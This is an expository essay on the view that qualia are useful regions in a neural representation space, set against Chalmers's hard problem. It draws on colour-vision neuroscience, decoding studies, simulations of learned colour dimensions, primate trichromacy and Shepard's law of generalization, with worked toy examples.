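# Qualia as Useful Regions in a Representation Space, and the Hard Problem of Consciousness

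## What the account claims and what the hard problem asks

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the red look of a ripe tomato, the smell of mothballs or the hurt of a burn. Physics and biology describe the world without mentioning these qualities, and philosophers and scientists disagree about how they fit into it. One family of answers treats a quale (the singular of qualia) as a region in a space of internal states. On this view, a nervous system arranges its signals so that signals for things worth treating alike end up close together, and to feel a particular quality is to be in one of the resulting regions. Critics reply that this may explain which qualities an experience has, but not why the processing comes with any experience at all. The philosopher David Chalmers named this difficulty the hard problem of consciousness.

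### Four terms

Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the word "quale" into philosophy in the nineteenth century, as Kind recounts in *Qualia* (2026). Its modern use dates from 1929, when C. I. Lewis applied it to recognisable characters of what the senses give us, which can recur in different experiences. Sense-data theorists held that someone who looks at an apple perceives it through a private, picture-like image, or sense-datum. Lewis's qualia were properties of that image, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The theory later fell out of favour, but philosophers kept the word and now use it for properties of experiences, whatever they think about how perception works.

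The term also remains ambiguous. When an apple looks red, "the quale" might mean the redness that seems to belong to the apple, or the property of the perceiver's inner state that makes the apple look red. Clark (2000) points out in *A Theory of Sentience* that Lewis used the word in both senses. The dispute over the hard problem concerns the quale in the second sense, as a property of the experience. Some writers include more in the term, for instance that qualia are private, impossible to describe, or not physical, but the plain idea of a felt quality doesn't require any of that.

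A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper about bats. There is something it is like to have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. "Experience" is a shorter word for the same thing. Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. As *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) summarizes it, a state is access conscious when it is available for reasoning and for controlling action and speech. The two normally occur together, and researchers rely on this whenever they take a person's report as evidence of what the person feels. But showing that someone can use a state does not by itself show that the state feels like anything.

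Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. That role consists of what produces the state, what it does, and how it interacts with other states. The standard example is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. Any creature with a state that plays this role can be in pain, whatever the creature is made of. In humans the state might be activity in C-fibres, the nerve fibres philosophers use as their stock example, but a Martian made of silicon could have a different state in the same role. Identity theorists, by contrast, hold that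 each type of mental state is a particular type of neural state.

A toy eye can illustrate the remaining term, representation space. The eye has two kinds of receptor, one responding best to long wavelengths of light and the other to medium ones. If a ripe fruit in sunlight produces responses of 80 and 40, the eye's state is the point (80, 40) on a sheet of graph paper. Every other state the eye could be in is also a point on the sheet, and the whole sheet is the eye's representation space. The distance between two points measures how different the two states are. If the same fruit gives (20, 10) in the shade and a leaf beside it gives (10, 20), then by Pythagoras the shaded fruit is about 14 units from the leaf and about 67 units from the fruit in the sun.

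The same idea applies to real nervous systems, though they need more numbers. Paul Churchland describes a taste as four activity levels, one for each pathway that carries signals from the taste receptors to the rest of the brain. A sweet taste is a high value on one pathway and low values on the other three. Colour needs three numbers, and Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, wrote that our colour sensations might turn out to be "three-element chords in some neural medium". A population of a thousand neurons gives a space of a thousand dimensions, which nobody can draw, but we can calculate distances in it the same way.

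A representation space is easy to confuse with a quality space. In Clark's definition, a quality space orders the qualities of a sense so that more similar qualities lie closer together. Orange, for example, lies nearer to red than to blue. Researchers map a quality space by finding out what people can tell apart and what seems similar to them. They map a representation space by measuring the internal states themselves. The two maps are not guaranteed to match. According to Fleming and Shea (2024), a core hypothesis of work in this area is that subjective similarity depends on the distance between the underlying representations.

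### The region account

With these terms in hand, one can state the view in four steps. Call it the region account.

1. A nervous system transforms its incoming signals, stage by stage, into further internal states.
2. The transformations bring the states caused by things worth treating alike close together in representation space, and move the states caused by things worth treating differently apart.
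3. Natural selection, over generations, and learning, within a lifetime, keep the transformations that pay.
4. To have a quale is to be in one of the resulting regions, a region being a bounded set of neighbouring points that the system treats alike for some purpose.

The toy eye shows what the transformations are for. In its raw space, the shaded fruit is close to a leaf and far from an identical fruit in the sun, so an animal that relied on closeness there would sort objects by brightness instead of finding food. Suppose a later stage divides the first response by the second. Both fruits now get the value 2 and the leaf gets 0.5. The animal can then find the fruit in any light with the simple rule "reach for anything above 1", and the values above 1 form a region. Which things are worth treating alike depends on the animal, though. One that only wanted to get out of the sun would do better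 to add the two responses, which gives 120 for the sunlit fruit and 30 for both the shaded fruit and the leaf.

Defenders of the account often use the example of ripe fruit because the disadvantage of lacking the region is easy to see. *The function of qualia*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, illustrates this with colour blindness. People who lack the normal experience of red and green also cannot make certain discriminations, and a monkey in the same position may be worse at spotting food. The post concludes that colours are "categorizing conclusions of our visual system".

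Steps 1 to 3 are claims about how nervous systems work and how they came to work that way. Experiments can support or undermine them, and someone who rejects the region account can accept all three. The disagreement starts at step 4, which is an identity claim, like the statement that heat is the motion of molecules. A physicist who says this means that heat is nothing beyond the motion, so it needs no separate explanation. Likewise, according to step 4, having the quale is the same thing as being in the region, not an effect of being there or something that regularly accompanies it.

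### Easy problems and the hard problem

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers divided questions about consciousness into easy problems and a hard problem. The easy problems are to explain how a system discriminates and categorises stimuli, integrates information, reports on its own states, focuses attention, controls its behaviour, and differs when awake from when asleep. Chalmers called them easy because each concerns how a system performs some function, and we can explain that by specifying a mechanism that does the job. He still guessed that the details would take a century or two of difficult work. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, it would have been a conceptual mistake to object that they had not explained how it is a gene, because being a gene is nothing more than doing that. The hard problem is to explain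 why and how physical processing comes with experience. Chalmers argued that someone who accepts an explanation of how a brain discriminates, integrates and reports information can still ask why anyone experiences it without making a conceptual mistake.

The hard-problem objection to the region account is that a full explanation of how a system gets into a region, and of what being there does for it, leaves open why being there feels like anything.

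### Which quality, and why any

Most discussions of this objection conflate two questions. Suppose someone touches a hot pan. Receptors in the skin fire, the signals pass through several stages of processing, and the resulting state makes the person pull their hand away, hold it under the tap, and be more careful with pans afterwards. The person also feels the particular pain of a burn.

We can ask two questions about the state a burn produces. The which-question is why the state has this quality and not another. Why does it feel searing, rather than like an itch, a pleasant coolness or the sound of middle C? The whether-question is why there is any experience in the state at all. Could someone snatch their hand away, swear and be more careful later without feeling anything?

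Explaining why a state feels the way it does does not automatically explain why it feels like anything at all. Suppose a burn feels as it does because its state lies close to the states for scalds and stings and far from the state for cool water. That would explain why the state feels like a burn, given that it feels like something, but not why it feels like anything. Conversely, if we discovered what distinguishes felt states from unfelt ones, we might still not know why a burn does not feel like an itch.

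Writers often emphasise one question over the other without saying so. Joseph Levine, who introduced the phrase "explanatory gap" in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), was mostly pressing the which-question. In a passage that Polger and Sufka quote, he observes that nothing about the firing of C-fibres seems to fit the feel of pain better than some other feel. Chalmers puts more weight on the whether-question, asking why all the information-processing does not go on "in the dark", but he also treats the particular quality of deep blue as part of the puzzle. The label "hard problem" therefore covers both questions in some texts and only the whether-question in others. In *A Role for Qualia* (2022), Rapaport separates the two, calls the whether-question the really hard one, and suspects that it may have to be answered before the which-question can be.

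Neuroscientists make a similar division between generic consciousness (which neural conditions make a state conscious rather than not?) and specific consciousness (which neural conditions give a conscious state this content rather than another?). The resemblance is only partial because, even if experiments confirmed which neural condition makes a state conscious, someone could still ask why it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the most common attitude among neuroscientists is to look for that condition and set the further question aside.

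### Who stands where

Rapaport presents the dispute as three statements that are each plausible but cannot all be true: the mental is functional, qualia are mental, and qualia are not functional. Defenders of the region account reject the third, or at least the claim that qualia are more than the states and relations a science of the brain could describe. They argue for this in different ways, and they do not all accept the four steps in the same form.

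Quality-space theorists such as Clark start from the similarities among experiences and try to characterise each quality by its place among the others. Clark warns that even a complete understanding of sensory qualities would leave the job of understanding sentience half done. Identity theorists such as Churchland start from the brain. For Churchland, a sensation of red is a state of the nervous system just as temperature is the mean kinetic energy of molecules. The fact that it does not strike us that way shows only that we have not learned to recognise it under its neural description, much as someone with no musical training hears a chord as one undivided sound and later learns to pick out the notes. Functionalists in the line of Daniel Dennett care less about the neurons than about what the states do. Dennett's *Quining Qualia* tries to discard the traditional notion of qualia and replace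 it with something more suitable, so a follower of Dennett might say either that qualia are useful regions or that there are no qualia, only useful regions. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger, a functionalist, sees no sharp line between a quale and the conclusion a laptop reaches when it scans its owner's face. An identity theorist who ties red to a particular kind of neural activity need not agree.

On the other side are Levine, Chalmers, Nagel and, until he changed sides, Frank Jackson, whose story of a colour scientist raised in a black-and-white room persuaded many people that physical knowledge leaves something out. They also reach different conclusions. Levine offered the explanatory gap as an epistemological argument about what we can make intelligible to ourselves, and a person can accept it while believing that pain is a physical state. Chalmers goes further and proposes that a theory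 of experience will have to be nonreductive, adding something to the usual explanations in terms of mechanism. He allows that experience may have an important cognitive role, but holds that explaining the role would not fully explain the experience.

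## How the senses turn signals into a space of similarities

Researchers have traced colour further into the nervous system than any other sensory quality, so it is the best test of the region account's first two steps, transforming and regrouping signals.

### From cones to opponent signals

The light that reaches a point on the retina is a mixture of wavelengths. In daylight, three types of receptor cell respond to it, the L, M and S cones, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Kotani and Ng (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, put the peaks at 560, 530 and 419 nanometres in their simulated eye. The L and M peaks are close together, so these cones respond alike to most lights. Only about one cone in twenty is an S cone.

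A cone's response is a single number that depends on how much light the cone absorbs, whatever the wavelength of that light, so a dim light near the cone's peak wavelength can produce the same response as a bright light far from it. One cone therefore carries no information about colour on its own. The information lies in the differences between the responses of different types of cone. Two lights look the same if they produce the same responses in all three types, even when they are physically different mixtures. Television screens depend on this. A screen has no yellow light source, but its red and green light together can produce the same three responses as the light from a lemon.

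The numbers in this example are invented. An animal looks at a ripe fruit in the sun, an identical fruit in the shade, and a leaf in the sun.

| | L, M, S | L + M | (L − M)/(L + M) | (S − (L + M)/2)/(L + M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in sun | 60, 30, 10 | 90 | 0.33 | −0.39 |
| Fruit in shade | 30, 15, 5 | 45 | 0.33 | −0.39 |
| Leaf in sun | 45, 50, 10 | 95 | −0.05 | −0.39 |

In raw cone responses, the sunlit fruit differs from the leaf by 15 in L, 20 in M and 0 in S, so the distance between them is √(225 + 400) = 25. It differs from the shaded fruit by 30, 15 and 5, a distance of √1150 ≈ 33.9. The sunlit fruit is therefore nearer to the leaf than to the shaded fruit in raw cone space.

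Next, cells in the retina and in the relay station between the eye and the cortex compare the cones' responses. They carry two difference signals, one comparing L with M and the other comparing S with L and M combined. Vision scientists call these signals cone-opponent because one type of cone raises the response while another lowers it. A third signal adds L and M and roughly measures brightness. The last two columns of the table are simplified versions of the two difference signals, each divided by the brightness signal.

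In the space those two columns define, both fruits sit at the same point, (0.33, −0.39), and the leaf lies about 0.39 away. The two fruits coincide because halving the light halves L, M and S alike, so the factor of one half cancels from the numerator and denominator. The brightness column still records the light level, and there the sunlit fruit (90) is close to the leaf (95) and far from the other fruit (45). An animal that kept all three signals could group things by colour for some purposes and by brightness for others.

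Dividing by brightness corrects for the amount of light but not its colour. Real shade is often bluer than sunlight because much of its light comes from the sky. Suppose that in the shade L and M halve but S stays the same, so the shaded fruit gives (30, 15, 10). Its second coordinate becomes −0.28, which puts it 0.11 away from the sunlit fruit. One remedy, proposed by Johannes von Kries around 1900, is to divide each cone type's response by its response to the surrounding light. If a white surface gives (100, 100, 50) in the sun and (50, 50, 50) in the shade, both fruits come out at (0.6, 0.3, 0.2). Standard formulas for predicting how a light will look, such as CIELAB, include some correction for the surroundings, but not always by division. According to *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, a related formula, CIELUV, subtracts.

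The names textbooks often give the opponent signals, "red-green" and "blue-yellow", are misleading, because a light that drives only one axis does not look pure red, green, blue or yellow. In *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016) describe the L-against-M axis as running from a reddish colour to cyan, and the S axis from lavender to lime. Colours that people judge to be evenly spaced are unevenly spaced in cone-opponent terms, so Goddard and Mullen (2025) conclude in *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography* that the full range of colour appearance needs further computation after the cone-opponent stage.

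Vision scientists understand only part of that computation. For any pixel of a scene, they can calculate the cone responses and the opponent signals and, under controlled laboratory conditions, roughly how that point of light would look on its own. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018) wrote that scientists could not predict from this what colour a whole banana would appear to have. *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, a conference abstract from May 2026 by Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues, still describes the neural mechanisms of colour appearance as not fully understood.

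### Measuring how alike two experiences seem

To find out whether any stage of this processing matches experience, researchers need a measure of experience to compare it with. They usually start from judgements about pairs, and Fleming and Shea list several ways to collect them. A person can rate how similar two colours look, pick the odd one out of three, arrange samples on a table so that similar ones lie close together, or choose which of several reference images is most like a target.

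The results go into a dissimilarity matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each stimulus, where each cell holds the dissimilarity of one pair. Similarity ratings sometimes need to be converted to distances first, because for many features perceived similarity falls off exponentially with distance. If similarity is e^(−d), then a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of 0.22 and a similarity of 0.4 to a distance of 0.92, so in this example a pair rated half as similar is about four times as far apart.

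Multidimensional scaling turns the matrix into a map. A computer places one point for each stimulus and shifts the points about until the distances between them agree with the matrix as closely as possible. A common measure of the remaining disagreement is the stress,

stress = √( Σ(d − δ)² / Σδ² ),

where δ is the dissimilarity of a pair in the matrix, d is its distance on the map, and the sums run over all pairs.

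In an invented example, someone judges red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red to be 5 apart, and red and green, and yellow and blue, to be 7 apart. These distances do not fit on a line. One of the best attempts puts red and blue at opposite ends, 8.5 apart instead of 5, and has a stress (a measure of misfit) of 0.38. In two dimensions, a square with sides of 5 has diagonals of 7.07, so it matches all six judgements with a stress of only about 0.007. The person's colour judgements therefore need two dimensions, with the colours arranged in a loop.

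Hues form a loop in human judgements of similarity. Violet and red lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but they look more like each other than like green. Adding lightness gives the space of colours the shape of a double cone, according to *Spaces in the Brain*, whereas the space of possible receptor responses is a cube. The nervous system has to transform the cube into the double cone somewhere between the eye and the judgement.

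Researchers use representational similarity analysis to find where in the brain this happens. They make a second matrix from brain recordings, in which each entry is the difference between the activity patterns that two stimuli evoke. The two matrices have the same rows and columns, so researchers can correlate them entry by entry. They don't need to know what any single neuron does, and they can use the same procedure to compare a person with a monkey, or a brain with a computer model.

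Suppose a person rates the sunlit and shaded fruits 1 apart in colour, and each fruit 8 apart from the leaf. In raw cone space, the distances are 33.9 between the two fruits, 25 between the sunlit fruit and the leaf, and 38.4 between the shaded fruit and the leaf. These distances correlate with the ratings at −0.19. In the opponent space, the corresponding distances are 0, 0.39 and 0.39, which correlate with the ratings at 1. A real study would need many more than three pairs, but the method would be the same.

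Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that this method, which compares dissimilarities pair by pair, cannot capture the shape of a space. For example, opening a narrow gap in a ring turns it into a horseshoe but changes most of the distances between its points very little. The dissimilarity matrices of the two shapes would therefore correlate well, even though the colour circle is closed and a horseshoe is not.

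### Colour in V1 and V4

V1 is the first area of the cortex to receive most of the signals from the eyes, and V4 comes several stages later. Fleming and Shea cite a finding that a computer can identify the colour a person is looking at from the activity in either area, but only the activity in V4 has the structure of the colour quality space.

*Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (Brouwer and Heeger, 2009) reports an experiment in which five people viewed patterns in eight colours in a scanner, one at a time, for 1.5 seconds each. The colours were equally light and equally far from grey, and they formed an evenly spaced circle in CIELAB, a colour space intended to make equal distances look like equal differences. To keep their eyes and attention steady, the participants watched a stream of letters in the centre of the screen and pressed a button whenever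 a black K followed a white one.

The scanner measured the blood's response to neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Averaged over a whole area, the response was about the same for all eight colours, so any information about colour had to lie in the pattern across voxels. Brouwer and Heeger trained a program on the patterns from all but one of the scanning runs, then had it identify the colours in the remaining run. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the data of all five people combined, the program was right 93% of the time for V1 and 73% for V4, so by this test alone V1 looks like the better colour area.

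To see how the patterns were arranged, they then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of patterns varies most, and plotted the patterns along the two leading directions. The V4 patterns formed a nearly circular loop with the colours in the right order. Patterns in VO1, an area just in front of V4, formed a similar loop with one colour out of place. In V1 the patterns for each colour formed tighter clusters, which is why the program could tell the colours apart so well, but neighbouring clusters did not always belong to similar colours.

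Brouwer and Heeger also trained a model on seven of the eight colours and tested whether it could identify the eighth. Accuracy in V1 fell from 81% to 45%, while accuracy in V4 hardly changed. The V1 pattern for orange was not halfway between the patterns for red and yellow, so those two patterns were little help in recognising orange. Simulated voxels that responded only to cone-opponent signals produced a jumbled arrangement resembling the one in V1. Turquoise and lime, for example, look fairly similar but drive the opponent signals quite differently. Brouwer and Heeger concluded, though only tentatively for V1, that the brain converts something close to the opponent code into a code close to perceived colour between V1 and V4.

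One weakness of the result is that the standard of comparison was CIELAB, a formula meant to fit people in general, rather than similarity ratings by the five participants. The difference between the areas was also smaller in individual participants than in the combined data, although V4 still had the better ordering across the group (p = 0.04). However, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) point out in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* that Brouwer and Heeger replicated the finding in 2013 using a colour space based on cone-opponency instead.

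*Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* used optical imaging of the cortical surface in monkeys and found that decoding accuracy for eight hues rose from V1 to V2 to V4, whereas in the human scans accuracy was highest in V1. These results conflict less than they seem to, because decoding accuracy depends on how the cells are laid out as well as on what they respond to. If cells that prefer different colours are evenly mixed inside every voxel, a scanner picks up little difference between colours, however many such cells there are. Brouwer and Heeger gave this warning about their own percentages, and their case rests on the order of the patterns. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* notes that recordings from single cells in monkeys have also recovered the geometry of colour space from V4 and its neighbours.

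Goddard and Mullen studied how the brain's responses to colour change over time, which a scanner blurs. They recorded the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, in steps of five milliseconds, while eight people looked at 14 hues. For each step, they trained a program to tell every pair of hues apart and used its accuracy to measure how dissimilar the two brain states were. They compared the resulting 14 by 14 matrices with three models, based on differences in cone responses, on distances in CIELAB, and on the names that each participant gave the colours. All three models fitted, partly because they resemble one another; the cone and CIELAB models correlate at 0.72. In the part of the data that only one model could explain, hues first fell into broad groups, with the greens bunched together, and later spread out within those groups. The similarities between colour states therefore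 depend partly on when the brain's activity is measured. The recordings could not cleanly separate the early visual areas from V4, so they do not test the difference between the two.

Fleming and Shea describe the 2009 result as suggesting that V4, and not V1, forms part of the basis of colour experience. Fink and colleagues propose that the neural basis of a family of experiences must share the structure of that family. By this rule, V1 handles colour at a stage before the experience. They present the rule as a way to compare candidates, since V4 does not match the colour space perfectly and some other area might match it equally well. The rule can eliminate an area with the wrong structure, but it cannot show that an area with the right structure is conscious, because a computer file of colour similarities would have that structure too.

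### Learning how many dimensions there are

This doesn't explain how a brain comes to have a colour space. The signals in the optic nerve are not labelled with the type of cone that produced them, and the cone types are scattered almost at random over the retina. Kotani and Ng asked whether a learning system that received only these signals could learn how many dimensions of colour its eye supplies.

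They simulated an eye with 256 × 256 cones that looked at photographs recording the full spectrum at every point. The eye drifted slightly, as real eyes always do, and its output passed through a model of the retina's wiring. A simulated cortex received the optic nerve signal O at time t and had to predict the signal a moment later. It did so in three operations. Φ converts the signal into an internal image, Ω shifts the image to allow for the eye's movement, and Ψ converts the shifted image back into a signal. Learning adjusts the operations to minimise the prediction error,

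E = ‖O(t+dt) − Ψ(Ω(Φ(O(t))))‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the signal that arrived and the signal the cortex predicted. Every point of the internal image is a list of N numbers, where N is deliberately larger than the number of colour dimensions, so the design does not dictate the answer.

The invented fruit shows how predicting a nerve signal is connected to colour. Suppose a point on the sunlit fruit falls on an L cone, which responds with 60, and the eye then drifts so that the same point falls on an M cone. A system that treated all cones alike would predict 60 again, but the real response is 30, so the squared error is 900. To do better, the system has to work out which cones are of which type and estimate the fruit's M response from the neighbouring cones. This amounts to recovering the full set of cone responses at each point.

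Kotani and Ng then tested the trained system with the method that James Clerk Maxwell used on people in the 1850s. A colour-matching experiment measures how many fixed lights, or primaries, a person must mix to match any given light. Most people need three, and people with red-green colour blindness need two. In the simulation, a program adjusted the primaries using only one number, the difference between the system's internal states for the mixture and the target light. It tried to match 100 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres, starting with one primary and adding another only after hundreds of random choices had failed.

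Colour vision developed as many dimensions as the eye had types of cone, from one to four. With three types, the system mixed the primaries in proportions that closely matched those human observers produced in a classic 1955 study. Its colour vision had one dimension after 700 training steps and two after 1,200, and the third came later. When Kotani and Ng removed the learning and used the nerve signals directly as the internal image, the matching test gave only one dimension, even though the eye had three types of cone.

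They also simulated an experiment that had been done on living animals. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues used a virus to carry the gene for a missing pigment into the cones of two adult squirrel monkeys. Dolgin (2009), in *Color blindness corrected by gene therapy*, reported that the monkeys had been unable to tell red from green since birth and could do so after the treatment. According to a summary from the US Department of Health and Human Services (2009), the result shows that early wiring does not prevent an adult brain from using a new kind of signal.

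In the simulation, Kotani and Ng first trained a cortex on an eye with only M and S cones, and then gave about 60% of the M cones the L pigment. Colour vision still had two dimensions right after the change, but it gained a third as learning continued. This also happened when the altered cones contained a mixture of the two pigments, which may be closer to what the virus did in the monkeys. Adding a fourth pigment to a three-cone eye could give a fourth dimension, depending on the pigment. A pigeon pigment that peaks at 506 nanometres did so with ordinary photographs. A pigment modelled on the fourth one that some people carry, which peaks at 545 nanometres, between M and L, did so only when Kotani and Ng added artificial colours with the greatest possible contrast between the cones. Everyday scenes apparently contain too little that would distinguish it from M and L.

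The simulation shows that prediction can be enough to produce the right number of dimensions. Kotani and Ng call it an existence proof. It leaves open whether real brains learn colour this way, and they suggest replacing their training procedure with a more biological one. The simulation establishes less about similarity, because a matching test checks only whether two lights are equivalent for the system. Stretching the internal space so that red and orange moved far apart would preserve every match but change the similarities. Kotani and Ng leave the uneven spacing of perceived colours to later work.

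The simulation doesn't show whether the system has experiences. The coloured pictures in the paper, which appear to show what the system sees, come from a separate table of numbers that Kotani and Ng fitted afterwards to translate the internal lists into red, green and blue for human readers. The lists are numbers that allow good predictions. The learning objective and the matching test would give the same results whether or not there is something it is like to be the system. The same question arises in a milder form for the monkeys. The evidence that they gained a new kind of experience is that they began to make new discriminations, which most people will find convincing because they already take monkeys to be conscious.

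### Sound and smell

Colour is an unusually simple case, with three receptor types and a small number of dimensions. In hearing, the inner ear sorts sounds by frequency along a strip of tissue, but similarity does not simply follow distance along that strip. Notes an octave apart, such as the A at 220 hertz and the A at 440, sound alike in a way that notes seven semitones apart do not, so psychologists have drawn pitch as a spiral that passes over the same point once per octave. Fink and colleagues observe that a C major seventh chord sounds more like an A minor ninth, which contains all four of its notes, than like an F sharp major seventh, which contains none of them. Humans have several hundred types of smell receptor, and similarities between smells can be hard to guess from their sources. Parmesan, for example, smells more like vomit than like mint. According to *Mapping the structure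 of neural states associated with conscious experience*, studies across the senses often find that stimuli which seem alike evoke nearby neural states. People can say which of two smells is closer to a third, but they struggle to say whether a smell or a sound is closer to a given colour. Fleming and Shea take such difficulties as a sign that experiences in different senses belong to separate spaces.

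## What makes a region of the space useful

A nervous system could group its signals in many ways. According to step 3 of the region account, selection and learning keep the useful groupings. A region is useful if an organism does better by treating the states in it alike than it would with some other grouping. Selection favors groupings that lead to more surviving offspring, while learning depends on what the nervous system registers as success or failure, such as a meal, an injury or a wrong prediction. These two standards can conflict. A strong liking for sweetness helped ancestors who seldom found enough sugar, but it harms many people who now have easy access to it.

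### Usefulness and accuracy

If someone holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same tepid bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Skin would make a poor thermometer, but it is better at warning an animal that its own tissue is heating up or cooling down, which the animal has more reason to care about than how hot the water is. Akins (1996), in *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states*, uses temperature as a central example in arguing that the senses work "narcissistically", representing things according to the organism's own interests rather than simply describing objective features of the world. Each hand is arguably still right about a relation between the water and the animal, since tepid water draws heat out of a warm hand and puts heat into a cold one.

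The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman separates usefulness from accuracy much more sharply. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Hoffman and colleagues prove a theorem that selection favours a strategy that pursues the highest expected payoff without estimating the true state of the world over one that estimates that state and then acts on the estimate.

In an invented example, an animal needs water with a moderate amount of salt. Four ponds have salt levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a drink from them is worth 0, 10, 10 and 0. The animal's salt sense has only two states. If one state covers levels 1 and 2 and the other covers 3 and 4, the sense preserves the order of the salt levels but doesn't help the animal choose, because each state is worth 5 on average. If one state covers 2 and 3 and the other covers 1 and 4, the animal can get 10 every time. It can't tell the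 freshest pond from the saltiest, but it doesn't need to, because a drink from either is worth 0.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that this amounts to accurate perception of payoffs, and that nobody can call a perception true or false before specifying what it represents (Leiter Reports, *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*, 2019). Another reply is that payoffs can change. Suppose the animal becomes short of salt, so that the ponds are now worth 0, 0, 10 and 10. The sense that kept the true order now earns 10, and the sense tuned to the old payoffs earns 5. Angelucci and colleagues similarly argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that in a changing environment some apparently useless information raises fitness, even when the two senses use the same number of bits. Hoffman and colleagues instead hold that more complicated changes in payoff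 increase the pressure against accuracy. The salt example suggests that the answer depends on how the payoffs change. If needs shift along a physical scale such as saltiness, a sense that preserves the scale stays useful.

The region account requires only that the regions be useful, whether or not they resemble properties of the world. A defender therefore cannot infer from the usefulness of redness that the tomato itself has redness, or anything much like it.

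### Ripe fruit and young leaves

SelfAwarePatterns' *The function of color* links the way red and yellow catch the eye to the reddish and yellowish colours of high-calorie fruit. The link is plausible, but the evidence from primates is mixed.

Most mammals have two types of cone, while apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia usually have three. In many American monkeys, the number varies within a single troop. The gene for their longer-wavelength pigment is on the X chromosome and comes in several versions, so a female who inherits two different versions has three types of cone, while males and the other females have two. Researchers can therefore compare animals with and without red-green vision as they feed in the same trees.

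Early calculations supported the idea that primates evolved three-cone colour vision to find fruit. Osorio and Vorobyev (1996), in *Colour Vision as an Adaptation to Frugivory in Primates*, modelled the cone signals and found that a third cone type helps an animal detect fruit against leaves. Dominy and Lucas (2001), in *Ecological Importance of Trichromatic Vision to Primates*, measured what four primate species ate in a Ugandan forest and concluded that leaves were the better explanation. The young leaves the animals chose were more tender and richer in protein than mature ones, and often redder. Only the red-green signal reliably distinguished them, whereas other signals were often enough to find fruit.

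In the wild, the extra cone type helps less than these calculations suggest. Hiramatsu and colleagues (2008) followed spider monkeys in Costa Rica and found that, at short range, those with two cone types gathered fruit as efficiently as those with three. Contrast in brightness predicted success better than contrast in colour. Melin and colleagues (2007) found that capuchin monkeys with two cone types were better at catching insects on surfaces, especially in dim light, perhaps because colour distracts from the texture and outline that reveal a camouflaged insect, though Melin and colleagues (2017) found that capuchins with three types ate conspicuously coloured fruit faster. But Fedigan and colleagues (2014) examined decades of records from wild capuchins and found that females with three cone types had not raised more surviving offspring.

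Faster feeding is the right kind of evidence that a region is useful, but it doesn't show how useful. A grouping whose advantage is too small to show up in a few dozen females could still spread through a population over thousands of generations. The insect results also show that a grouping that helps with one task can hurt with another. An animal that treats colours as important does worse when the useful difference is in texture.

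Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, offers a conjecture about why colour is three-dimensional that does not depend on any particular food. Measured daylight varies along about three dimensions: from bright to dim, from reddish to greenish and from bluish to yellowish. An animal with three dimensions of colour could correct for these changes and see a surface as the same colour at noon, at sunset and in the shade. Three numbers still cannot describe a surface fully, because the ways in which natural surfaces reflect light vary along roughly five to eight dimensions. Shepard grants that the gain from a third cone type may be only marginal for many animals active by day, including American monkeys.

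### Guessing how far a region extends

Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry that turns out to be good. No other berry will be exactly like it, so the animal has to guess how different a berry can be and still be good. The psychologist Roger Shepard based a general theory on this problem, first published in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science* (Shepard, 1987). In the animal's representation space, all the good berries fall within what Shepard calls a consequential region. The animal knows one point in the region but not the region's size or where its edges are.

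In the simplest case, the space has a single dimension, such as hue, and every region is an interval. The known berry is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of length s. A second berry at distance d lies in the same interval only if the known berry is at least d from the interval's end in that direction. This is true for a fraction 1 − d/s of the known berry's possible positions if s is greater than d, and for none if s is smaller. For example, if the interval has length 10 and the second berry is 4 units away, the fraction is 0.6.

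The animal does not know s, so it averages over every length, giving each a weight p(s):

g(d) = ∫ p(s) (1 − d/s) ds, over all s greater than d.

Here g(d) is the probability that the second berry is good too. Shepard showed that one choice of weights gives an especially simple answer:

p(s) = (4s/m²) e^(−2s/m),

where m is the mean length. These weights follow from assuming as little as possible. If the animal knows nothing about regions except their average size, the least committal assumption is that lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short intervals and few long ones. But a long interval is more likely than a short one to contain the berry that the animal happened to find, in proportion to its length. Multiplying the exponential by s produces the formula.

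In the integral, the s in p(s) cancels the s in the denominator of (s − d)/s, which leaves (4/m²)(s − d)e^(−2s/m). Writing u for s − d takes a factor e^(−2d/m) outside the integral, and what remains, (4/m²)∫u e^(−2u/m) du, equals exactly 1. So

g(d) = e^(−2d/m).

A berry at half the mean length, d = m/2, has probability e^(−1), or about 0.37, of being good.

Other weights with the same mean change the result surprisingly little:

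| Weights on region length | d = m/2 | d = m | d = 2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every region has length m | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| All lengths from 0 to 2m equally likely | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Shepard's weights | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

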